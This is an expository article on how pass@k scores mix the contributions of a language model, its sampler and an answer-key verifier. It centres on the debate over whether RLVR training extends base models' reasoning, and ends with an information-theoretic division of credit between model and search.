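# Crediting an ability to a language model alone or to the model with its sampler and verifier

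## The three parts behind a measured success: model, sampler and verifier

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to text. Repeated runs on the same mathematics problem yield different outputs, some right and some wrong, so researchers draw many outputs and have an automatic checker search them for a right one. A model that fails on almost every try can reach a high score this way. The score then depends on the model, the sampler (the procedure that draws outputs from the model) and the verifier (any procedure that accepts, rejects or scores an output). How much of the credit belongs to the model alone is disputed.

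### How a model and a sampler produce an output

Language models work on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given any stretch of text, the model assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The probability of a whole output is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditioned on the prompt and the tokens before it. If x is the prompt and y₁, y₂, …, y_T are the output's tokens, then P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × …, with one factor for each token. A base model is a language model that has finished pretraining, the first stage, in which it learns to predict the tokens of a very large body of text, but has not had further training such as reinforcement learning.

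The sampler turns the model's probabilities into text. It draws a first token, appends it to the prompt, obtains the model's probabilities for the next token, and repeats until the text ends. Its most important setting is the temperature T. The sampler raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they sum to one. Two tokens with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2 become roughly 0.94 and 0.06 at T = 0.5, and 0.67 and 0.33 at T = 2, so a low temperature concentrates the draws on the most probable token and a high one spreads them out. Many samplers also exclude very unlikely tokens. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step, so it gives the same output each time. The number of tries also counts as part of the sampler.

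The probability p that a single try is right therefore depends on the model, the prompt and the sampler's settings together. It is the sum of the probabilities of all outputs that would count as right. Any particular page of reasoning is very unlikely to appear word for word, but a great many differently worded pages can end in the same answer.

Most of these outputs contain a chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before its final answer. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a parking lot with three cars where two more arrive. A model can reply "5" at once, or first write out that there are three cars, that two more arrive and that 3 + 2 = 5. Writing out the steps considerably raises accuracy on problems that need several steps. But a verifier for mathematics usually checks only the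 final answer, so a faulty chain that happens to end in the right number passes.

### What a verifier does with the outputs

A verifier may be an answer key, a set of unit tests for a program, a proof checker or another language model. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a function that takes a question and a response and returns a score. An oracle verifier never errs on what it checks, usually because it holds the benchmark's answer key. Few fields have anything close to an oracle verifier. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) lists code with a test suite, proofs with a proof assistant and numerical answers with a key, and adds that even a test suite can pass a wrong program.

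According to *LLM-as-an-Improver* (2026), generation produces the available solutions, and verification selects which of them the system returns. A verifier that only ranks finished outputs cannot select a solution that the sampler never drew.

Verifiers can also change the model itself, through training. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) for one such procedure. The model produces outputs for a set of prompts, a verifier checks each one, and the results serve as the reward. Training then makes accepted outputs more probable, often with a penalty for moving the model too far from its starting point. Earlier reinforcement learning on language models mostly took its reward from a second model trained on human preferences. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, RLVR suits mathematics and coding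 because programs can check correctness there, and the reward is less noisy than human preference. But correct outputs may be so rare that training hardly ever has one to reward.

### Pass@k

The standard measure of success over many tries is pass@k, the share of problems for which the verifier accepts at least one of k samples. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) and much later work call it coverage.

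The measure comes from code generation. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) presented Codex, an OpenAI model trained on public code. Comparing a program with a reference solution works badly, because two programs can look different and do the same job, so the researchers ran Codex's programs against unit tests. They counted a problem as solved if any of k programs passed, a method they took from Kulal and colleagues' 2019 work on code translation. On HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written problems, Codex solved 28.8% with one sample per problem and 70.2% with 100.

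For a single problem the arithmetic is short. If the tries are independent and each is right with probability p, then all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k, and so

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

One of Chen and colleagues' sample problems had a p of only 0.005. By this formula, a hundred tries at it would include a working program about 39% of the time.

In practice nobody knows p, and researchers have to estimate pass@k from a finite number of samples. Chen and colleagues draw n samples for each problem, with n at least as large as k (they used n = 200 for values of k up to 100), count the number c that pass, and compute

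1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k).

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k samples out of n, and C(n − c, k) is the number of ways to choose k samples that are all wrong. The fraction is therefore the chance that k samples drawn at random from the n are all wrong. When fewer than k samples are wrong, that chance is 0 and the estimate is 1. The estimator that Chen and colleagues use is unbiased, meaning that its average over repeated experiments equals the true value. Putting c/n in place of p in the first formula gives estimates that are too low on average. With p = 0.01, n = 200 and k = 100, they average about 55%, against a true value of 63%.

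Two details matter when reading published pass@k scores. First, the best sampler settings change with k. For a Codex model with 679 million parameters, Chen and colleagues found that a temperature of 0.2 was best for a single try and 0.8 was best for a hundred, because more varied samples offer more distinct chances of success. Second, a benchmark's pass@k is the mean over its problems, and it can't be calculated from the mean of p. If a model never solves one problem and solves another 2% of the time, its average success rate is 1%, but its pass@100 over the two is 43%, not the 63% it would be if the model solved each problem 1% of the time. Bay and Yearick prove that this shortfall occurs whenever the success rate varies from problem to problem.

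### From many samples to one returned answer

A user normally wants one answer. Returned-answer accuracy is the share of problems for which the answer given to the user is correct, and it depends on the rule for choosing that answer from the samples.

Best-of-N draws N samples and returns the one that a verifier scores highest. If the verifier is an oracle, best-of-N returns a correct answer whenever the samples contain one, so its accuracy equals pass@N. Chen and colleagues interpreted pass@k as the score of the best of k samples, chosen by an oracle with access to the unit tests. They also recognized that this differs from using Codex for autocompletion, where the user has no tests available and wants to see a single suggestion.

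Majority vote needs no verifier. It returns the most common answer among the samples, even if that answer has less than half the votes. Wang and colleagues, who named the method self-consistency, sample multiple chains of thought and count only the final answers. They hypothesized that correct chains tend to agree on an answer more often than mistaken ones do. On GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems, voting over 40 samples raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B from 56.5% with greedy decoding to 74.4%.

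The selection gap, pass@k minus returned-answer accuracy for the same k samples, measures how often a right answer is sampled but not returned. Chen and colleagues made an early measurement with Codex-S, a version of Codex with additional training on self-contained functions. At least one of 100 samples worked for 77.5% of the problems, but choosing the sample with the highest average log-probability per token, a measure of how probable the text is under the model, gave a working program for only 44.5%. Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, gave 150 competition problems to three open models and drew 16 responses for each. The majority vote was right in 78.4% of cases and a right answer was present in 87.7%, a gap of about nine points. *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026) reports a pass@16 of 68.93% on a set of hard problems, but the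 selected answer was right only 37.99% of the time. The gap there grew from 22 points at eight samples to 31 at sixteen. Because the gap varies this much, no fixed correction to a pass@k score gives the accuracy a user would get.

Papers use the term "generation-verification gap" for two different quantities. Saad-Falcon and colleagues use it for the selection gap, which counts right answers that the system produced but did not return. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) uses it for the amount by which a model's accuracy at recognising correct solutions exceeds its accuracy at producing them. "Generator–verifier gap" is a clearer name for this second quantity, which compares two skills of a system.

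### One problem with a one per cent chance

If p = 0.01 for a problem, one try succeeds 1% of the time. A hundred tries contain at least one right answer with probability 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%, and a thousand tries almost certainly contain one. If an answer key checks the samples, the system returns a right answer whenever there is one, so with a hundred tries the user also receives one about 63% of the time.

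Without the answer key, the same hundred samples can be put to a vote. If the model gives one particular wrong answer 30% of the time, that answer gets thirty votes on average and the right one gets a single vote. *Reasoning Planning for Language Models* (2025) gives an upper bound on the chance that the vote picks the right answer in such a case. With N samples and a wrong answer whose probability q exceeds the right answer's probability p, that chance is below exp(−N(√q − √p)²), which here is about two in a billion.

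The vote can still fail when the wrong answer is much less common. If the wrong answer has a probability of only 5%, the chance of a correct vote is at most 22% with a hundred samples and about two in ten million with a thousand. More samples help the system that has the answer key, but they push the vote towards the wrong answer. *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) proves in general that if any wrong answer is more probable than the right one, the chance of a correct vote goes to zero as samples accumulate.

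*On the Effect of Sampling Diversity in Scaling LLM Inference* (2025) explains that voting needs the right answer to be the single most likely one, whereas best-of-N benefits from any nonzero probability on it. A low p therefore doesn't defeat the vote by itself. A right answer with a probability of 1% would win in the long run if every wrong answer were even less likely.

### Two descriptions of the same case

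People can accept all of these numbers and still disagree about what the model can do. One view is that the model can solve the problem but rarely does, since the right solution came from the model's own distribution and the answer key only identified it. *Get Hint-Augmented GRPO Done Right Through Activation Steering* (2026) takes this view when it suggests that a model that fails on one attempt may have a "latent ability" to solve the question given more tries. A latent ability is one that a model is said to have although it does not show in ordinary use. *The Flexibility Trap* (2026) similarly treats pass@k as a measure of reasoning potential.

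The rival description is that the model with a verifier can solve the problem and the model alone cannot. About ninety-nine of the hundred samples are wrong, and in this arrangement the answer key is used to separate them from the correct ones. Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025) add in *Beyond Pass@k* that any p above zero brings pass@k close to 1 once k is large enough, so a high score may reflect luck as much as reasoning. On one set of probability problems with only 30 different answers, a model reached a pass@k of 100% with 8,192 tries. They propose counting only the problems on which a model's success rate reaches a stated threshold, and a problem with p = 0.01 would fail any threshold above 1%. A milder response is to keep k small. *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) stops at 32 because very large values give flawed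 reasoning more chances to reach a correct solution by luck.

People who choose different descriptions disagree about which components count as part of the system whose ability they are describing.

The choice affects how we judge what reinforcement learning adds. Suppose that RLVR raises p on the example problem from 0.01 to 0.6. The success rate on single tries rises by 59 percentage points, but pass@1000 rises by almost nothing, since it was already close to 100%. Someone who credits the ability to the model alone will say that training made an existing ability reliable, while someone who credits it to the model, sampler and verifier together will say that the model acquired an ability it had lacked. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026) identifies pass@k as the evidence base for the debate over whether RLVR extends a base model's reasoning or only sharpens its sampling. That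 debate took its present form with Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*.

On either description, a p of 0.01 differs in practice from a p of zero, because RLVR can reinforce a right solution only if one appears among the training samples. Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, calculates that at p = 0.01 a group of eight samples contains no right answer 92.3% of the time. GRPO, a widely used training algorithm, scores each sample relative to the others in its group, so a group of eight failures gives the model little or no direct signal about that problem.

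## The argument that base models can already solve what trained models solve

Yue and colleagues compared the pass@k of models before and after RLVR on the same problems, with k as high as 1,024. They argued that if RLVR gives a model new reasoning abilities, the trained model should solve more problems than the base model however many tries each gets. The trained model did solve more with one or a few tries, but with tens or hundreds the base model caught up and, in most comparisons, went ahead. They concluded that the trained models' reasoning abilities come from the base models and do not go beyond them.

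### The models and the sampling

For mathematics, Yue and colleagues started from base models in Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and from Meta's LLaMA-3.1-8B. Most of the trained versions came from SimpleRLZoo, a public set of models that other researchers had trained with GRPO on GSM8K and MATH problems, rewarding only correct answers. The test problems ranged from GSM8K's school arithmetic to AIME24, the 30 questions of a 2024 American mathematics competition.

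Both versions of a model received the same prompt, without worked examples, and the same sampler settings. The temperature was 0.6 and the length limit was 16,384 tokens. A top-p setting of 0.95 restricted each draw to the most probable tokens that together held 95% of the probability. The largest k was 128 on GSM8K, MATH500 (500 competition problems) and Minerva (quantitative problems in science and mathematics), and 1,024 on AIME24.

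Similar comparisons covered programming problems and mathematics problems with pictures, but they started from models that were not strictly base models. The programming model CodeR1-Zero, for example, started from a version of Qwen2.5-7B that Alibaba had already trained to follow instructions. The results for code and images therefore show what RLVR changed, but not what pretraining alone provided.

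### The crossing curves and the coverage tables

The trained model's pass@k curve starts higher but flattens early, and the base model's curve climbs more steeply until the two cross. On Minerva, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead of its trained version at k = 128. Yue and colleagues also tested Oat-Zero-7B and DAPO-32B, two RLVR models known for strong AIME24 scores. Base models overtook these too, after starting nearly 30% behind on AIME24.

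A trained model might gain the ability to solve some problems and lose the ability to solve others, which the total number solved can hide. The researchers therefore sorted the problems by which version of Qwen2.5-7B solved them.

| Solved by | AIME24, 1,024 tries | MATH500, 128 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Both versions | 63.3% | 92.4% |
| Only the base model | 13.3% | 3.6% |
| Only the trained model | 0.0% | 1.0% |
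| Neither | 23.3% | 3.0% |

The pattern in programming was similar. In a run of about fifty LiveCodeBench problems, the starting model solved 23, including all but one of the 20 that CodeR1-Zero solved.

The small numbers in the third row need careful reading because the base model failed on so few problems. On AIME24, it failed on only seven. On MATH500, it failed on 20 of the 500, and the trained model solved five of those, or a quarter. When the researchers gave the base model 1,024 tries, it solved all five of these too. A fair comparison would also give the trained model 1,024 tries at the 18 problems that only the base model had solved.

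Mayilvahanan, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found in *MATH-Beyond* that existing open base models solve nearly all of MATH-500 and AIME 2024 given enough tries, such as 1,024. They infer that the usual reinforcement learning methods mostly sharpen solutions a model already had, and they offer a new benchmark for methods meant to go further. But their finding also makes the older benchmarks weaker evidence, because no training method could show much new ability where the base model already solves nearly everything.

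### Whether the solutions themselves were already there

Two models can solve the same problem in different ways. To find out whether the trained model's solutions were also available to the base model, Yue and colleagues used perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is under a given model. For an output y of L tokens,

perplexity = P(y | x)^(−1/L).

A perplexity of 1.2 means that the model gave the tokens a typical probability of 1/1.2, or about 83%. For each of two AIME24 problems, the researchers drew 16 responses from Qwen2.5-7B and 16 from its trained version, then computed the base model's perplexity on all of them. The perplexities of the trained model's responses fell in the lower part of the range for the base model's own responses, so they resembled the outputs that the base model is most likely to produce. In a further test on ten problems, the base model's perplexity on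 the trained model's responses fell as training continued.

These results fit the view that RLVR concentrates probability on solutions the base model could already produce, but they cover only two problems. Perplexity also averages over tokens, so a low value can't rule out that a solution depends on a step the base model would almost never take. In a response of 1,000 tokens, a single step with a probability of one in a million raises the perplexity by only about 1.4%.

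Distillation, which trains one model on solutions written by another, had a different effect. DeepSeek made DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the output of its much larger reasoning model, R1. The distilled model's pass@k stayed clearly above the base model's across the whole range of k. Yue and colleagues conclude that distillation can give a model new reasoning patterns from its teacher. The result also serves as a control because it shows that pass@k at large k can detect a wider range of solved problems when there is one. But DeepSeek had used reinforcement learning to make R1, so the experiment doesn't show whether R1's reasoning patterns were all present in R1's own base model.

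### From an accepted sample to a problem within the model's scope

The inference from these measurements to an ability of the base model has several steps:

1. Among k samples that the base model produced for a problem, the verifier accepts at least one. **The oracle verifier enters here, to find the accepted sample.**
2. The accepted sample has the right final answer or passes the tests. **This relies on the verifier being an oracle.**
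3. The sample reached its answer by valid reasoning, and not by luck.
4. The number k is small enough that people can afford to draw that many samples.
5. If a model produces a valid solution within an affordable number of samples, the problem is within the model's scope.
6. Therefore the problem is within the base model's scope.

The conclusion is about the model alone, although the evidence came from a model, a sampler and an oracle. The fifth premise connects that evidence to the conclusion. Yue and colleagues adopt this premise as a convention, treating a problem as within a model's "potential scope" if any of the k samples is correct, so no experiment can confirm or refute it. Someone who thinks that being able to solve a problem includes being able to tell the solution from the failures can accept every measurement and still reject the premise.

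Researchers need an answer key to compute both pass@1 and pass@1024, so using one is not itself the problem. For pass@1, the key grades an answer that the user would have received anyway, but for pass@1024, researchers also need it to find a right answer among the failures.

A conclusion about training also requires the premise that nearly all the problems a trained model solves are within the base model's scope. The evidence for this premise comes from the coverage tables, which use the same oracle for both models.

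### How Yue and colleagues defend the inference

On their project page, Yue and colleagues respond to the complaint that they should have used majority vote. They write that they want to measure the limit of what a model can solve, not its practical usefulness. They also reject the conclusion that reinforcement learning is useless, since it helps models find right answers in fewer tries. For someone who will ask for one answer and use it, the relevant measure is pass@1, on which the trained models do better.

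Yue and colleagues read chains of thought by hand to check whether correct answers were lucky guesses. On GSM8K, they looked at problems that a model solved at least once but less than 5% of the time. The base model had 25 of these, and for 24 of them at least one correct answer came with a valid chain of thought. The trained model also had 25, and 23 met the same test. For AIME24, they first removed the problems that Qwen2.5-7B could occasionally guess without any reasoning, which left 18 of the 30. The base model solved seven of the hardest remaining problems. One case was unclear, and five of the other six had a valid chain. The trained model solved six, and four had valid chains.

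So the base model's samples did include valid solutions to most of the problems checked, which supports the third premise. But finding them took an answer key and then a person who read the reasoning, acting as an additional verifier. Finding one valid chain per problem also doesn't show how many of the other accepted samples were sound. Advocates of CoT-Pass@K, a metric that counts a sample only if its answer is correct and its reasoning is valid, report that RLVR does extend what models can solve in mathematics.

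Yue and colleagues' remaining defence is that base models succeed at k = 128 or 1,024, which present budgets allow. They concede that if k were astronomically large, "even uniform sampling over the token dictionary would stumble upon the correct reasoning path". Their project page gives the chance of producing one particular text at random as 1/V^L, where the vocabulary V is about 30,000 tokens and the length L is more than 200. That is less than one in 10^895. They add that reinforcement learning with millions of samples might find a solution whose probability is one in 10,000 or 100,000, but is very unlikely to find one whose probability is one in 10 billion.

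This reply separates base models from random typing, and it also makes the boundary depend on the sampling budget. An example on the same page shows this. The AceReason-Nemotron paper reported that, with 64 samples, its reinforcement-learning model solved four AIME24 problems that its starting model failed. When Yue and colleagues gave the starting model more tries, it solved three of the problems within 1,024 samples and the fourth after 5,120. Training therefore extended the model's scope by all four problems at a budget of 64 samples, but by none of them at 5,120.

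### The strength of the claim

Yue and colleagues have stated their conclusion more firmly in some places than in others. In the abstract of the October 2025 version, they still write that current training "does not elicit fundamentally new reasoning patterns". In the slides for their NeurIPS 2025 talk, they write more mildly that the gains from current RLVR come mainly from more efficient sampling and "rarely expand reasoning boundary", and they limit the finding to current RLVR in the open-source community. On the project page, they respond to a question about whether they claim that reinforcement learning can't take reasoning beyond the base model by writing that they are "not making such a strong claim".

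The word "rarely" fits Yue and colleagues' own data better. In a controlled experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-7B with six RLVR algorithms on 2,000 problems from Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level problems, and tested the results on 821 other Omni-MATH problems and on MATH500. At k = 256, all six trained models beat the base model on MATH500, by 0.2 to 1.2 points. On the Omni-MATH test problems, three were ahead of the base model, by at most 0.6 points, and three were behind. These leads amount to a handful of problems and hardly demonstrate new abilities, but they conflict with the paper's statement that base models consistently overtake trained ones as k grows.

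### The sampling efficiency gap

Yue and colleagues use the same experiment to compute the sampling efficiency gap, which is easy to confuse with the crossing curves. The gap is the base model's pass@256 minus the trained model's pass@1. They treat the base model's score as an upper bound and use the gap to measure how far the trained model is from it. On the Omni-MATH test problems, they report gaps of 42.6 to 43.9 points, although their tabulated scores give 41.0 to 45.3. Both ranges put the gap above 40 points for every algorithm, and they conclude that existing methods are far from optimal.

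The crossing curves compare the two models using the same number of tries and the same oracle. The sampling efficiency gap compares one unaided try by the trained model with the best of 256 tries by the base model, chosen by an oracle. The GRPO results show how much this difference matters.

| Comparison on Omni-MATH test problems | Trained model | Base model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| One try each | 25.1% | 10.2% | Trained model leads by 14.9 |
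| 256 tries each, same oracle | 68.3% | 69.1% | Base model leads by 0.8 |
| One try against 256 with an oracle | 25.1% | 69.1% | Base model leads by 44.0 |

If the trained model's own pass@256 replaced the base model's, the gap would still be 43.2 points. Nearly all of the 44 points therefore come from the extra tries and the oracle, and less than one point comes from any difference between the models. The figure has almost no value as evidence that the base model is more able than the trained one. It does make sense as a target for training, because after perfect training, the model would solve on every try each problem that the base model solves once in 256.

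### When the curves cross

The length of training matters a good deal. Yue and colleagues tested their GRPO model at three points in the same run.

| Training steps | Omni-MATH test, pass@1 | Omni-MATH test, pass@256 | MATH500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% | 96.2% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% | 97.2% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% | 96.0% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% | 95.4% |

With 256 tries per problem, the trained model led the base model by a point on MATH500 after 150 training steps but trailed it by 0.8 points after 450. Between steps 150 and 450, the base model's lead on Omni-MATH grew from 0.8 points to 5.2, and the trained model's pass@1 rose from 26.1% to 42.5% on the training problems but only from 25.1% to 28.3% on the test problems.

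Trained models produce less varied output, so extra tries help them less, even if they have learned something new. To see how much of the crossing this explains, the researchers raised the trained model's temperature until the average uncertainty of its token choices matched the base model's. Its pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's. The test is inconclusive, because a model can vary its wording from token to token and still reach fewer different final answers.

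Zhou locates the damage in what he calls boundary problems. These are problems that the base model solves less than 10% of the time but would solve with a probability above 40% in 256 tries, which corresponds to a p between about 0.2% and 10%. In theory, training should help with them. If the algorithm could average over all possible outputs, the new success rate would be

p′ = p·e^β / (p·e^β + 1 − p),

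where β sets how strongly the reward counts against the penalty for moving away from the base model. This is larger than p whenever p lies between 0 and 1. With β = 5, a p of 0.01 becomes 0.60.

But actual training uses small groups of samples, and many of those groups contain no correct answer to a boundary problem. Meanwhile, updates from other problems change the same parameters and can make a rare solution even rarer before it has appeared often enough for training to reinforce it.

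Zhou models the outcome with a threshold. Training makes the model always succeed on problems whose p is above the threshold and always fail on those below it. If two problems have p = 0.3 and p = 0.01 and the threshold lies between them, training raises the average pass@1 from 15.5% to 50%, because the gain on the easier problem far exceeds the loss on the harder one. The trained model stays at 50% however many tries it gets. The base model overtakes it at the eighth try and averages 96% at 256 tries, when it would solve the easier problem almost certainly and the harder one 92% of the time. Real training doesn't divide problems this sharply, but the example shows how one process can raise pass@1 and lower pass@k.

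Changes to the training procedure have had mixed results. When Yue and colleagues raised the number of samples per problem from 8 to 32, pass@k at large k improved a little, but the base model still scored higher once k was large enough. A uniform penalty for moving away from the base model left pass@1 about the same and made pass@128 much worse. Zhou applies such a penalty only to problems that the base model gets wrong in all eight samples, and trains normally on the rest. In three training runs of Qwen2.5-7B on Omni-MATH, this gave higher pass@1 and higher pass@k at large k than ordinary GRPO.

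Zhou's method preserves solutions that the base model could already reach, and he does not claim that it finds new ones. His account implies that new solutions have to come from outside the model's usual samples, for instance through distillation or search, but he presents this as a prediction for later experiments. In their conference slides, Yue and colleagues propose more varied training before reinforcement learning, training on problems at the edge of what the model can do, feedback on intermediate steps, and interaction with tools.

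The result may also depend on scale. The most capable model that Yue and colleagues tested was Magistral-Medium, which the French company Mistral had trained from one of its earlier models using only reinforcement learning. With one try, it solved about seven more AIME24 problems than its starting model and eight more from the 2025 competition, but the difference shrank steadily as the number of tries grew. They had also planned to compare DeepSeek-V3 with R1-Zero, the version that DeepSeek trained purely by reinforcement learning, but their hardware produced only about 50 tokens per second, too slow for thousands of long samples. They leave open whether the result would hold if developers used as much computation for reinforcement learning as for pretraining.

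## How much of a success the verifier can supply

Yue and colleagues' comparisons use an answer key to pick out a right output from as many as 1,024 samples. The number of samples limits how much information the key can contribute. This limit can be measured in bits, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If the limit is well below the information in a right answer, the model or luck must supply the rest, but if the limit is above it, the key may have supplied everything.

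### The information in a choice among samples

Suppose the sampler draws N outputs before the verifier examines any of them, and the verifier only chooses which one the user receives. Someone who already has a numbered list of the outputs needs only the number of the chosen one to know the result. Ten yes-or-no questions are enough to find one item in a list of 1,024, because each question halves the list. In general, the number of the chosen output carries at most log₂ N bits. Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, similarly notes that log₂ |H| bits, rounded up, are enough to specify any one of |H| hypotheses.

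In the notation of information theory, let A be the answer key, Y the list of samples and J the number of the chosen sample. Then

I(A; J | Y) ≤ H(J | Y) ≤ log₂ N.

Here I(A; J | Y) is the information about the key that the choice gives to someone who has the list, and H(J | Y) is that person's uncertainty about the choice beforehand. A verifier that can also reject every sample has N + 1 possible verdicts, which hardly changes the figure. Even an oracle can't exceed the bound, because it can only choose from the list.

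Success rates lead to the same limit. If a single sample is right with probability p, then at least one of N samples is right with probability at most Np, because the chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their chances. Choosing among N samples can therefore raise the success rate by at most a factor of N, or log₂ N bits. Each additional bit requires doubling the number of samples.

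The choice often conveys much less than the maximum. If 1,024 samples contain only 40 different answers, picking one conveys at most log₂ 40 ≈ 5.3 bits.

The bound also depends on the samples being fixed in advance. Suppose someone guessing a three-digit number learns after each try whether one particular digit is right. They need at most ten tries per digit, or 30 in total, whereas they might need 1,000 if each verdict covered only the whole number. When later samples can respond to earlier verdicts, each yes-or-no verdict can add up to one bit. A system that revises a program after reading which tests failed can therefore get far more information from its verifier than one that picks from a finished list. RLVR also uses the verdict on every sample, so the log₂ N bound doesn't limit how much information training can get from a verifier. But training on random rewards can also raise scores,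 even though Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Probe with Participation Trophies* that such rewards carry no information about which answers are correct.

### Guessing with an answer key

Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. If all 1,000 values are equally likely, the answer contains log₂ 1000, or 9.97 bits, of information. Choosing one of 1,024 samples can convey 10 bits, so an answer key used to make that choice can in principle supply the whole answer, whatever produces the samples.

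A guesser that picks one of the 1,000 numbers uniformly at random on each try has a pass@1024 of 1 − 0.999^1024, or about 64%. It falls short of 100% only because it repeats guesses, so its 1,024 picks include about 641 different numbers on average. A guesser that tried the numbers in order would reach the right one within 1,000 tries.

| Tries, with an answer key | Uniform guesser, 1,000 possible answers | Uniform guesser, 30 possible answers |
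|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 3.3% |
| 32 | 3.2% | 66.2% |
| 128 | 12.0% | 98.7% |
| 1,024 | 64.1% | over 99.99% |
| 8,192 | 99.97% | over 99.99% |

Uniform guessing could match some of the results that Yue and colleagues report. Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of the 30 AIME24 problems in 1,024 tries, and its trained version solved 19. With the same number of tries and the same answer key, a uniform guesser would solve 19 on average, and would solve 23 or more about one time in ten. On their project page, Yue and colleagues also credit a starting model with an AIME24 problem that it solved only after 5,120 tries. A uniform guesser would have a 99.4% chance of finding the answer in that many tries.

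The models were not guessing uniformly. A uniform guesser is right about once in a thousand tries on every problem, whereas a language model is often right on some problems and almost never right on others, where it repeats the same wrong answers. Yue and colleagues also found valid reasoning in most of the cases they checked by hand. But a pass@1024 score on three-digit answers can't alone show that a model did better than guessing, and the base model leads at large k.

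*Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* uses a much lower limit of k = 32. The baseline gives this limit some support, since the guesser solves only about 3% of AIME problems in 32 tries. The paper adds that a very large k makes it harder to tell models apart, as one would expect when even a guesser approaches 100%.

Answers are much easier to guess on some tasks than on others. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) has a rubric that grades benchmarks on this from 0 to 3. A task gets 0 if its structure makes successful guessing extremely unlikely, such as by requiring working code, and at least 2 if uninformed guessing would pass 10% of the time or more. On a single try, the chance of guessing the answer to an AIME problem is far below 10%. But if each guess is checked against an answer key,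 a uniform guesser's chance of having succeeded exceeds 10% by the 106th try. A rating of how guessable a benchmark is therefore needs to state the number of tries.

### Dividing the credit between the model and the search

Bits also offer a rough way to divide the credit for a success. Choose a reference guesser, and let q be its chance of being right on one try. Let p be the model's chance. Then

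−log₂ q = log₂(p/q) + (−log₂ p).

The left side measures how unlikely success was for the reference guesser. The term log₂(p/q) is the model's share, the amount by which replacing the guesser with the model reduces that improbability. The remaining term, −log₂ p, is the search's share. It belongs to the sampler and the verifier together, since the search needs both extra samples and a way to choose among them. This share also fits the earlier bound, because a system needs at least about 1/p samples to succeed reliably, and choosing among that many conveys up to −log₂ p bits.

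An AIME answer is one of 1,000 integers, so a correct answer represents log₂(1000), or 9.97 bits, relative to a uniform guesser. If a model solves a problem once in 256 tries, the model supplies log₂(1000/256), or about 2 bits, and the search supplies the other 8. Most of the credit then goes to the search, even though the model is almost four times as likely as the guesser to be right on any one try.

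Now take a program of 200 tokens that passes a strict set of tests, again with p = 1/256. If the reference guesser picks tokens at random, as in the calculation on Yue and colleagues' project page, it has about 10^895 possible texts to choose from. Suppose, generously, that 10^300 of these would pass. The total is then about 1,980 bits. The search still supplies 8 of them, and the model supplies the rest. No practical number of samples would let the search supply a large share, because even 40 bits would take about a trillion tries.

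The same pass@256 can describe very different achievements, because the answer key may account for nearly all of the success in finding a correct number, while a verifier can account for very little of the success in writing a long program that works. This comparison depends heavily on the choice of reference guesser, however, as a few alternatives show.

| Task and reference guesser | Total bits | Model's share | Search's share |
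|---|---|---|---|
| AIME answer, any number from 0 to 999 | 10.0 | 2.0 | 8.0 |
| AIME answer, only multiples of 4, when the answer is one | 8.0 | 0.0 | 8.0 |
| 200-token program, random tokens | about 1,980 | about 1,970 | 8.0 |
| 200-token program, a weaker language model that succeeds once in a million tries | 19.9 | 11.9 | 8.0 |

If a guesser can tell from the wording of a problem that the answer must be a multiple of 4, only 250 numbers remain to choose from, and the model's 2 bits of credit disappear. For programs, a random string of tokens is a very weak reference. Most of the 1,970 bits come from writing something that looks like code at all, which a much smaller model can also do. If the reference is a weaker language model instead, the larger model still gets more credit than the search, but no longer almost all of it. The division of credit is therefore an illustration rather than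 a measurement of ability, since bits measure how improbable a success was, not how difficult or valuable it was.

The model's share can also be negative. If a model gives the right AIME answer only once in 4,000 tries, perhaps because it assigns high probability to a particular wrong one, its share is −2 bits, and a user with an answer key would do better by guessing numbers at random. The AIME24 problem that took 5,120 tries may be such a case, although a single success gives only a rough estimate of p.

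For questions about training, the natural comparison is with the model before training. In the earlier example, RLVR raises p from 0.01 to 0.6. The search supplied 6.6 bits before training and supplies 0.7 afterwards, so training moves 5.9 bits (log₂ 60) from the search's share to the model's. The model now does by itself most of what used to require many tries and an answer key.

### How strict the tests have to be

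The program example assumed strict tests and would not hold with weak ones. If a test suite checks only whether a function returns the correct yes or no on ten inputs, a function that flips a coin for each input passes once in 1,024 runs on average. The expected results contain just 10 bits of information, about as much as an AIME answer. Passing those tests therefore provides little more evidence about a program, however long it is, than a correct three-digit answer would.

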